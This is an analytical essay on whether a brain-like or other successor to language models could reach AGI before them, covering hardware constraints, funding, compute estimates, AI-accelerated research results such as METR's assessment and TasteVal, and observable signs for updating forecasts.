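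So the basic design of language models has improved mostly in rare jumps, while the data have improved through a lot of gradual work. A system that learned from its own experience couldn't use most of the work on data, but it might not need it. The experiments can't show whether such a system would need some other kind of gradual work, such as building thousands of environments for it to practice in.

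Changes whose benefits grow with scale are also easy to miss. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than existing ones in small experiments and still beat them at large scale. Forethought is more hopeful that such a method would be found, arguing that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so easily that someone would soon notice. The need to test at large scale favors researchers with access to large computers, unless the next method works as well on a single gaming chip as Byrnes expects.

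### From a first paper to AGI in seven years

The writer who gave a new approach practically no chance of reaching AGI within seven years could cite language models as evidence. By October 2025, seven years after GPT-1, they had not reached AGI. Even among people who expected AGI soon, most thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14 years from GPT-1.

Byrnes replied that someone in 2018 would have found the next seven years of progress in language models just as hard to believe. At the time, the best AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test, and by 2025 language models were solving new International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He also thinks the next approach could develop faster, because the data centers, software tools and experienced engineers that language models initially lacked now exist. Another commenter doubted that tools designed for today's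 methods would help much with a very different one.

If language models reach AGI in 2028, it will have taken 11 years from the transformer's first paper. Alexander thinks that most of the five years between that paper and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat from the beginning. A new method that skipped four of those years would take seven. But the transformer is one of the most successful ideas in the history of AI, and most new methods will do much worse. Even a rival that took only seven years would need to have had its first paper by 2023 to reach AGI by 2030.

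## Hardware, money and software tools that favour language models

A better method than today's could still be delayed by several years because the available chips run it badly. Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Deep learning at first lost this lottery, and Hooker blames unsuitable hardware for much of the long wait between the first convolutional networks and their success. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by 1989, but they ran them on ordinary processors, which move all their data to and from memory through one narrow channel. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games, can do a huge number of simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network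 to recognize cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

### Designs that run badly on GPUs

GPUs are fastest at multiplying large matrices, because they can use each number many times once they have fetched it from memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices involves 2 million numbers, and the chip uses each one in 1,000 multiplications. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a transformer's computation. In training, a transformer can also process every token of a text at once, while a recurrent network must process them in order.

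Several ideas from the brain don't fit this pattern. In a spiking network, only a few units fire at any moment, so the chip has to fetch scattered weights and may use each one only once. A network with most of its connections removed has a similar problem, unless the missing connections form regular blocks. In capsule networks, groups of units repeatedly vote on which larger object they belong to. Hooker reports that capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but terribly on GPUs and other AI chips, which may be part of the reason they never became dominant.

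Learning throughout life is also hard to run efficiently on these chips. Training a language model involves processing a large batch of tokens between weight updates, but an agent that learns from its own stream of experience, as Sutton wants, gets only one new moment at a time. Developers could keep the chip busy by running thousands of agents with shared weights, but that is a different design from one agent learning its own job.

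Software can also help determine which approaches succeed. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, two programming languages that suit logical rules. People who wanted to build neural networks mostly had to write low-level code themselves. Now the standard tools are for deep networks, and someone whose algorithm needs an unusual operation may have to write code to run it efficiently on each kind of chip. Few people can do this well, and the companies that train language models employ many of them.

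Benchmarks also favour language models. A system that could learn chemistry as fast as a good student would still fail a chemistry exam if it had not read anything yet. A language model would do well on the same exam, and its next version would do slightly better. Those scores are much easier to show to investors than an ability to learn quickly.

Recurrent networks also needed far more computation than transformers in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a disadvantage that better chips wouldn't remove. This suggests that the transformer didn't win only by luck. The hardware lottery better explains what happened to ideas that nobody could test properly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if chipmakers keep optimizing for transformers, researchers may neglect text diffusion, which applies the method of image diffusion models to writing. Text diffusion could be better in the long run,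 though the paper doesn't show that it would be.

Researchers can also influence what chipmakers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write software for new kinds of chips before those chips are common, which would help create a market for them. Chips that support some sparse networks were already on sale when Hooker wrote. But she says a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that the investment pays off only if people will use the chip for more than three years. A chipmaker would have good reason to wait for evidence that a brain-like algorithm works, but researchers might need the chip to produce that evidence.

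### What the alternatives have raised

Most of these amounts come from Transformer. The figure for Safe Superintelligence dates from November 2025, so it may be out of date.

| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models for planning | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
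| World Labs | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

These amounts add up to about $6.3 billion, less than OpenAI's revenue in a single quarter. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies, which own the largest data centers, were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, though not all of that will pay for AI.

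Even this comparison overstates how much money the alternatives have. Safe Superintelligence may be working on a better way to train language models, Unreasonable Labs uses language models, and a company that generates explorable worlds isn't necessarily building an agent. AMI Labs and Ineffable have the clearest claim to be working on something like brain-like AGI, and they have raised about $2 billion, which would cover OpenAI's costs for about nine days.

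OpenAI's customers covered slightly less than half of its costs in the third quarter, so the common description of a cycle in which revenue from one model pays for the next is only half true of OpenAI. Investors paid for the rest because they expect language models to earn much more. If investors stopped expecting that, OpenAI's advantage would shrink quickly, but the startups might also find it harder to raise money.

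A company with a large budget also doesn't necessarily have a large research budget. OpenAI has to spend money serving a huge number of users, while a startup like Ineffable, which doesn't have a product yet, can spend nearly all its money on one idea.

### What a lifetime of learning would cost

All this money matters much less if a brain-like algorithm needs little computation. The usual way to estimate how much it needs is to ask how many operations a brain performs while a person grows up. Joe Carlsmith studied the first part of this question for the foundation Open Philanthropy, looking for the number of operations a second that would be enough to do any mental task a person can do. People often take a figure of 10¹⁵ from his work, give or take a few factors of ten. Someone aged about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to

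10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* used a slightly lower figure, 3 × 10²³, and estimated that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. The table applies the 2025 price to different estimates of the brain's computation.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | Cost of one lifetime | Lifetimes that $1 billion would buy |
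|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $6,700 | 150,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | $67,000 | 15,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $670,000 | 1,500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $67 million | 15 |

If the estimate of 10¹⁵ is right, or a hundred times too high, any of the billion-dollar startups can afford to try many ideas at full scale. If it is a hundred times too low, each startup can afford about 15 full-scale attempts. That might be enough for a team that already knows what to build, but it is very few for one still looking for the algorithm.

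Cheap computation doesn't supply the algorithm, though. The commenter thinks AGI might arrive around the time when people can afford lots of experiments on this scale, and they can afford them now. But the commenter doesn't think such reasons alone justify more than about a 25% chance within ten years, and would put it at around 20% if progress in language models fizzled out. Someone else asked why the estimate should use one lifetime when evolution needed vastly more trials to produce the brain. The commenter gave that view some weight, but less than the one-lifetime view, because evolution seems "insanely inefficient".

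Electricity isn't a serious obstacle either. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* pointed out that a machine could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker. The brain uses 20 watts, so such a machine would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Byrnes goes further in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, where he calls 10¹⁴ operations a second a "very conservative upper bound" and notes that one gaming card, the RTX 4090, can do 8.3 × 10¹³. At that speed, though, a card would need about 38 years to perform the 10²³ operations of a lifetime. His guesses of one gaming chip and perhaps a couple of weeks of training allow for only about 10²⁰ operations, a thousand times fewer. He thinks the true requirement is below his upper bound, so the figures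 are consistent, but the bound alone doesn't support the guess. If he is wrong by that factor of a thousand, a team would need about a thousand cards, which a well-funded startup could easily buy.

The more serious problem is that these estimates count arithmetic and ignore memory. Carlsmith warns that memory and the speed of access to it also matter. A reply to Byrnes's estimate accepts that signals cross about 10¹⁴ synapses a second, but objects that this activity is very sparse and that GPUs handle it differently from a brain. Another commenter asked OpenAI's o3 model how many GPUs it would take to follow as many connections per second as a brain, and passed on its answer of 5,000 without checking it. The answer assumes that one GPU can follow 200 billion connections a second and that a brain follows 10¹⁵.

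Running 5,000 GPUs for 10⁹ seconds would cost about $2.8 billion, assuming each rents for $2 an hour. With the reply's figure of 10¹⁴, the cost would be $280 million, about 4,000 times the table's estimate for the same brain. So the hardware lottery could still matter a great deal for a brain-like algorithm that is cheap in principle. Storage is also a constraint, because one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would fill the memory of more than 4,000 gaming cards.

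These larger figures apply to software that copies the brain's connections one by one, which brain-like AGI doesn't have to do. If programmers could rewrite the brain's learning algorithm as large matrix multiplications, as they did for vision, the smaller figures would be more realistic. Nobody can say whether that is possible without knowing what the algorithm is.

### Whether the data centers would help a successor

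The chips that companies bought for language models could also train whatever comes next. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computation for a model the size of a human brain. Having those chips already would shorten the time between the discovery and AGI.

Greenblatt expects the crude early versions of a new method to need about 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, though they might be better than people at specific tasks. A single training run of 1,000 lifetimes, at 10²⁴ operations each, would cost about $670 million at the 2025 price, which is most of what Ineffable or AMI Labs has raised. Greenblatt expects developers could scale up fairly fast while big data centers were still available, but much more slowly once they had to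 wait for factories to make more chips. Another commenter agreed that the first AGI would use a lot of computation, even if a later version needed only 10¹⁸ operations to train, which would cost less than a dollar.

If Greenblatt is right, developers using a new method would probably reach AGI in a data center built for language models, even if a small laboratory invented the method. A startup could rent the chips or sell itself to a company that owns them. If Byrnes is right, the data centers are mostly irrelevant to who reaches AGI first.

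A method that runs poorly on GPUs would benefit much less from the build-out. It might have to wait two to three years for a new chip, and hardware made from new materials could take 10 to 20 years. If language models again have a median of three years to AGI, a three-year wait for chips would halve the chance that the new method is ready before they reach it.

Language models also have a timing advantage, because they benefit from every new data center as soon as it opens, while a successor can't benefit until somebody discovers it. More computation therefore makes language models more likely to reach AGI first, if they can reach it at all. If they can't, it shortens the wait for a successor.

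### Whether the companies would switch

Alexander thinks the leading companies will avoid new paradigms while scaling works. That seems right about their spending, but it is too strong about their research, since he also expects them to have proposals "lying around" if scaling stops, and somebody must have worked on those.

Transformer lists some of this work. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world. Meta later hired Tim Brooks, who was leading that effort, to work at its Superintelligence Labs on models that generate several kinds of media. Microsoft is developing models that create video game environments in real time. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, though a language model with a new architecture would still be a language model. These projects show that the companies do not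 want to rely on a single approach, but most are a long way from an agent that learns throughout its life.

A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, as a sign that leading companies aren't too locked into their methods to innovate when returns diminish. But o1 was an easy change for OpenAI, which kept its pretrained model, chips and customers and added a new kind of training. Replacing pretraining would put far more at risk.

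Silver and LeCun both left senior research posts to start their own companies, which suggests a limit to what their former employers will support. They may have wanted more control or a larger share of the profits, but people with that much influence would have had less reason to leave if their employers had been ready to invest heavily in their ideas.

Google's history shows that a company can change direction when it has to. DeepMind had concentrated on reinforcement learning, but it scrambled to catch up in language models after OpenAI turned them into a successful product. It could presumably return to reinforcement learning if a rival's agents began to win customers from Gemini. But if Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI, Google will get no such warning from the market.

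## Whether language models will discover their own successor

A company could also get a new method without committing to one in advance, because its language models might discover it. In this scenario, language models never become AGI themselves, but they get good enough at AI research to invent the algorithm that does. Transformer suggests that the conflict between scaling language models and building alternatives may then have been a "false dichotomy".

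The scenario requires language models that can make a discovery thousands of researchers have missed, but still can't do a substantial share of other intellectual work. The uneven abilities of today's models make this combination less odd. AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't yet do Epoch's ordinary work to the standard Epoch expects of its staff. AI research also suits language models better than most jobs do, since many experiments give results within hours or days.

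Byrnes doubts that a language model can absorb a new concept and keep building on it for months. Inventing a new kind of learning might require that ability, so if he is right, language models may be unable to discover their own successor.

### From an idea to a large training run

Suppose a model is looking for a way to let a network keep learning without forgetting. It would have to:

1. Propose a change to the learning algorithm.
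2. Design a small experiment to test the change, write the code and run it.
3. Judge the result, since a better score might come from the idea, from a lucky choice of settings or from a bug.
4. Train a much larger network to see whether the advantage lasts.

AI already does most of the coding in the second step. Models can propose many ideas, but they are worse at recognizing which ones deserve months of work. The last step still depends on people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it might soon.

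Small experiments can also mislead an automated researcher, as they do people. Gundlach and colleagues warned that a method could do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and a system that drops every method that fails a small test would never find it. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI needs only one gaming chip to train, this problem mostly disappears, because even a full-scale test would take little compute.

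### How much AI already speeds up research

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. Their main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers unreleased models too. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

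| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

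Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of progress in algorithms, which bear most directly on whether AI is finding better ways to learn. The case is weaker without the internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. But the result surprised people who knew the subject well, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

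If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more training computation and find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 units of progress a year. For the total to double to 2 units a year while computation still contributes 0.5, algorithms have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before.

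Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental computation matter equally:

speed of progress in algorithms ∝ √(labor × experimental computation)

With no extra chips, tripling the speed of progress would take nine times the labor. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Ten times the labor here means researchers who think and work ten times as fast, which is worth more than ten times as many researchers.

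Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. The formula also assumes that labor can make up for a shortage of experiments equally well no matter how much labor there is. If researchers already have far more ideas than they can test, more labor will help less than the formula predicts.

In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. An executive's remark about the company's own progress is much weaker evidence than an outside assessment like METR's.

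Kavukcuoglu was talking about building the next Gemini, and METR's benchmarks measure how well language models do well-specified tasks. METR's finding is therefore evidence that AI can help improve a known method very quickly, but it is little evidence about whether AI can find a different one.

### Choosing an experiment and choosing a problem

The ability to judge which experiments are worth running is often called research taste. The post *TastyBench* explains that taste matters so much for automated research because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same amount of computation.

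*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill on eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research at leading companies. The model being tested chooses an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the outcome, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model can't score higher by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

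Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as that standard and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small or large. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling about every 14 months before that.

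Final scores on the same tasks show no such acceleration. Part of the reason could be that scores rise slowly with computation. Suppose each doubling of computation adds five points. A model that finishes six points ahead of an expert could then have matched the expert with 2.3 times less computation. If scores rise even more slowly near the top, steady gains in score would look like rapidly accelerating gains in efficiency.

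TasteVal's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but the test assigns the problem to every model. So TasteVal shows only that a language model can be better than good human researchers at making progress on a problem someone else has chosen. The transformer's inventors also had to decide that removing recurrence was worth trying.

Models do much worse when they have to judge what is worth doing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on new tests at METR. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction,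 because nobody can quickly confirm that a choice was right.

This kind of judgment is also hard to test. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model also scores well on the benchmark by agreeing with experts, and most experts in computer vision would have ranked neural networks low in 2010. A model that could spot the next paradigm might therefore score badly.

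### Algorithms that machines have found

AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025), which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a good example of a language model discovering algorithms. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes. The system runs and scores each new version, then keeps a varied collection of good ones for the next round.

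AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method, known since 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It sped up an operation used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. This last result is a small example of a language model improving its own training.

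In all these cases, people chose the problem and defined success. Gemini's training became slightly cheaper, but Gemini still learned the same way.

Another DeepMind project, which did not use a language model, went further by having a machine work out the learning rule itself. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, including David Silver, replaced formulas written by people, such as the one for temporal-difference learning, with a second neural network. This network takes in an agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards that followed, and determines how the agent should change its behavior and predictions.

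Many agents then learned to play 57 Atari games under this rule. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the second network so that agents trained with it would collect more reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on those games, including the rule behind MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it. A rule discovered on a wider range of environments performed better still.

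The machine had considerable freedom. The agents made some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and the second network had to learn how to use them. It learned to correct earlier predictions with later ones, which is also the central idea of temporal-difference learning. But the researchers had given the machine the general form of an agent, some predictions with fixed meanings, the goal of maximizing reward and a fast supply of games with exact scores. The project found a new rule within reinforcement learning, which is a bigger step than tuning a known rule but a much smaller one than finding a new kind of AI. This is the most relevant result for anyone who agrees with Sutton about what is missing.

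This kind of search can work without anyone understanding a new concept, so it could avoid Byrnes's objection that language models can't build on one. But it needs partly right attempts to score better than wrong ones. Suppose an algorithm depends on ten design choices with ten options each. If every correct choice raises the score, a program can settle them one at a time in at most 100 trials. If the score changes only when all ten are right, the program may have to try all 10 billion combinations. If each training run takes one gaming chip and two weeks, as Byrnes estimates, a company with 10,000 such chips could do about 260,000 runs a year and would need about 38,000 years to try them all.

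Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look irrelevant until it is nearly finished, which would make it hard for language models to find through incremental search. The search would be easier if each of the brain's innovations was useful when it appeared, as one commenter argued it must have been. Language models have also already read much of the neuroscience that might narrow the options. A company could have thousands of agents attempt the speculative syntheses that Marblestone says academics have little incentive to write, although someone would still need a way to tell which of the resulting theories was right.

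### Research tool or inventor

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he doesn't expect language models to discover their own successor. He thinks they will probably help people find the new paradigm, but only in the way that Google and PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, already do. He writes that there have always been useful research tools, and he doesn't expect language models to be fundamentally different.

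Comparing language models to search engines already looks wrong for work inside a well-defined problem, because a search engine can't decide which experiment to run next or prove a theorem that experts have failed to prove for decades. The comparison looks more accurate for choosing the problem, which people still did in TasteVal, AlphaEvolve and the Atari project. Byrnes could accept everything these systems have done and still maintain that a human will have the decisive idea.

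Marblestone told Transformer that even if scaling doesn't solve continual learning automatically, a scaled-up model "might invent a way" to solve it, as a researcher would. But he doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to get outside the current paradigm.

Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI does, and concluded that Claude would lead that research by the middle of 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Todd thinks it could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the data cover research on language models. Claude could lead all of that research without ever looking for a different kind of AI, particularly if Anthropic kept rewarding it for making the next Claude better.

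In June 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that an idea can go undiscovered for a long time despite large rewards. He imagined someone replying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, and answered "Maybe! But not necessarily." Companies then spent far more than that on AI in general, and 17 months after his essay, a mathematician working with Claude had a proof. The example now supports his argument less well. If the missing learning algorithm is like the Riemann hypothesis, we should expect AI to have a good chance of finding it.

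The comparison is weaker than that because mathematicians had stated exactly what they wanted to prove, and Lean could check every step. A researcher looking for the brain's algorithm has no such statement and must train a candidate to test it. The proof also has about 17 million lines, although Byrnes used the example to suggest that the answer might be simple and elegant. A successor that AI found in the same way might be an enormous program that works for reasons nobody understands, and people could reach AGI without learning whether intelligence has a simple core.

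### How this changes what it means to arrive first

If Claude invented a brain-like algorithm and the resulting system became the first AGI, the forecasting panel described earlier would classify it as brain-like, because the panel would judge the system by how it learned. The same event could also fit Greenblatt's prediction, since his 65% covers language models being the main route to AGI "or at least" to fully automated AI research. He could therefore be right about language models while Byrnes was right about the first AGI.

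The arrival times of the two kinds of AGI would also stop being independent. The earlier calculation assumed that language models can reach AGI and will take a median of three years. A successor to the transformer had a median wait of nine years and a 27% chance of arriving first. If AI made the search for a successor three times as fast, which is about what ten times the labor would give in Cotra's formula, the median wait would drop to three years and the chance of the successor arriving first would rise to about 48%. This assumes that AI helps people find new paradigms as much as it helps them improve the current one, and so far there is evidence only that it helps them improve the current one.

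The same assumption would shorten the wait for AGI if language models can't reach it themselves. Byrnes's range extends to 2050, but AGI could be less than decades away, because 12 more years of research at the old pace would take four at three times that pace. People who are sure that language models will fail therefore have as much reason as anyone to follow how quickly the models are automating research.

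This route would also change who develops the successor first. Byrnes pictures researchers with toy models publishing their work online, but the companies with the strongest internal models would be best placed to automate the search, and they already own the chips to scale up the result. Their lead might be short, because Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew how, if it needs as little computation as he thinks.

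## Signs that another approach is overtaking language models

A useful sign is one that people can observe in advance and that is clearly more likely under one position than another. Rising benchmark scores don't qualify because they fit both positions. Even *A Bear Case*, a 2025 forecast that no known way of improving AI will reach AGI, expects progress to continue.

Bayes's rule shows how much a sign should change someone's mind. Suppose someone gives a rival approach a 30% chance of reaching AGI first and language models 70%. The sign is that by the end of 2028, a system that didn't start as a language model learns several unfamiliar computer jobs about as fast as a person. Suppose the chance of seeing this is 20% if a rival is going to win and 2% if language models are. (All these figures are invented.) If the sign appears, the chance that a rival wins becomes

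(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 81%

If a strong sign doesn't appear, the chance that a rival approach will win drops only from 30% to 26%, because even a winning rival would probably need more time to produce one. Seeing a weak sign also changes the chance little. If another startup is 90% likely to raise $1 billion when a rival approach is going to win and 80% likely when it isn't, news of the funding raises the chance from 30% to about 33%.

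### Eight signs and where they stand

Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but people who choose one beforehand can't reinterpret the result later. In this table, a rival is a system whose main network didn't start as a language model.

| Sign | Measure and threshold | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal results for equal computation | A rival matches a language model trained with the same number of operations on a broad set of intellectual tasks | No public case |
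| Steeper scaling curve | A rival improves faster than language models on the same test over three tenfold increases in computation | No public case |
| Human-sized experience | A rival learns ten unfamiliar computer tasks with at most twice the practice a person needs | No; Dreamer 4 used about 2,500 hours of recorded play for one game |
| Training computation | A leading company spends over half of it on a rival | No sign of this, but companies don't publish the shares |
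| Paying customers | Rivals earn $1 billion a year from general intellectual work | No public case; released world models are mainly for exploring |
| Senior researchers | In one year, twice as many research leaders leave language models for rivals as move the other way | Unclear, with famous cases in both directions |
| Independent replication | Two unconnected groups reproduce a rival's main result, including on tasks its inventors didn't choose | No public case for a general-purpose rival |
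| Slower language models | The best score on the Epoch index rises less than 7 points in a year, half its recent rate, while computation keeps growing | No; the latest record came faster than the trend |

A steeper scaling curve could give the longest warning, because it can appear while the rival approach is still far behind. Suppose a rival trained with 10²⁰ operations needs 50 times as much computation as a language model for the same result, but this disadvantage halves with every tenfold increase in the rival's computation. The rival would draw level after about 5.6 tenfold increases, at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about twice the figure *Foom & Doom 1* gives for GPT-4's training, so a small laboratory could spot the trend long before it could afford a run that size. A shared test would be hard to find, however, because an error in predicting video can't be compared with an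 error in predicting words.

Information about how companies divide their computation is very poor. In July 2026, Byrnes vaguely recalled hearing that RLVR took more than half of the computation used to train language models. A reader of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* replied that an AI had guessed about 20%, based on public models and hints about private ones. Byrnes changed his figure to 20% and asked anyone who knew more to tell him.

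Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because RLVR is part of how companies build language models, and giving it a larger share of computation doesn't mean they are switching to a rival approach. Another reader asked why companies would use 20% of their computation on RLVR when it teaches a model so little per token. The best answer in the comments was that companies put extra computation wherever it helps most, and pretraining has diminishing returns. One commenter estimated that ten times as much pretraining computation removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable error. A company could therefore move most of its computation to reinforcement learning while the model still got most of its abilities from pretraining.

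Researchers' job moves are also weak evidence so far. Silver and LeCun left senior posts to build alternatives to language models, while Karpathy joined Anthropic to work on pretraining. These are only a few famous people, and researchers also move for money or control. A proper count would include the less famous people who run training teams, but nobody seems to publish one.

Replication matters more because it can show that a result depended on lucky settings or a convenient choice of task. DeepMind's system discovered a reinforcement learning rule that also worked on games not used to find it, but the same team ran both tests. Outside researchers rebuilt Titans on a small scale, with mixed results, but Titans is a language model, so even a full success would have strengthened language models rather than a rival approach.

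The eight signs aren't independent. One impressive result could draw researchers, investors and replications within months. Someone who multiplies their odds by 10 for the result, 3 for the researchers who switch and 3 for the new investment has raised them by a factor of 90, mostly because of one event.

The order in which the signs appear could also be informative. If Alexander is right about when companies would switch, progress in language models should slow before companies move computation to another approach. He adds in Astral Codex Ten that a successor would probably start from the level language models had reached and improve at about the same rate. A chart of the best AI scores might then show only a short pause at the switch, which someone watching only that chart could miss. If a rival overtook language models while they were still improving quickly, that would be evidence for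 Byrnes's view over Alexander's.

### Signs in favor of language models

The clearest sign in the other direction would be a language-model agent that runs a company unaided. Byrnes's version requires $1 billion a year in revenue, but an earlier milestone would be a new company that stays profitable for a year with no person making or correcting its decisions. Byrnes expects language models never to manage this kind of project, so even a fairly small company would count against his view, provided it had to deal with changing customers and didn't just sell one product through a website. There is no public case of this yet.

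Another test would be whether a language-model system can learn an unfamiliar profession on the job. The first profession should be one whose rules people have invented and kept off the internet, and the system should improve for several months at about the rate of a new employee. Success on the games in ARC-AGI-3 is a small step towards this, but the games are short, and a profession takes months or years to learn.

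A model's score on long tasks can rise sharply without the model learning any new concepts. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, so in practice it never succeeds. If RLVR raises the chance per step to 95%, the model succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time, even though it could already do each step occasionally before RLVR. Byrnes uses this example to question an NVIDIA paper that reported entirely new ways of solving problems after RLVR. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who just wants the task done, but someone looking for new concepts should also check whether the model could do the individual steps before RLVR.

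Byrnes's comments suggest another sign, a model whose correct reasoning has become so unfamiliar that experts need months of study to learn its concepts. This would be evidence that the model had built something new. For comparison, a teenager who starts number theory and becomes a research mathematician will eventually write notes that would have baffled her younger self, even where they use ordinary words. Byrnes argues that RLVR can't have changed language models that deeply, since people can still mostly follow the models' written reasoning.

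A commenter objected that readable reasoning doesn't rule out new ideas, since human experts also have insights they can't at first put into words and later explain in familiar language. Unreadable reasoning doesn't prove that a model has new ideas either, because a 250,000-page attempt to explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, might be unreadable only because of its length. Stronger evidence would be people learning a new concept from a model and using it elsewhere.

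Byrnes says it is "tricky" to turn the limit he has in mind into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models will never wipe out humanity, develop technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy. He is less sure, but leans towards thinking, that they couldn't even wipe out humanity. If either prediction failed, people would find out far too late to use the information.

### When the warning could come too late

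Most of the eight signs would appear only if a rival approach were useful for some time before it reached AGI. Byrnes forecasts that such an approach would go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less, which leaves little time for those signs to appear. He wouldn't rule out a single training run that turns a system nobody would notice into a superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

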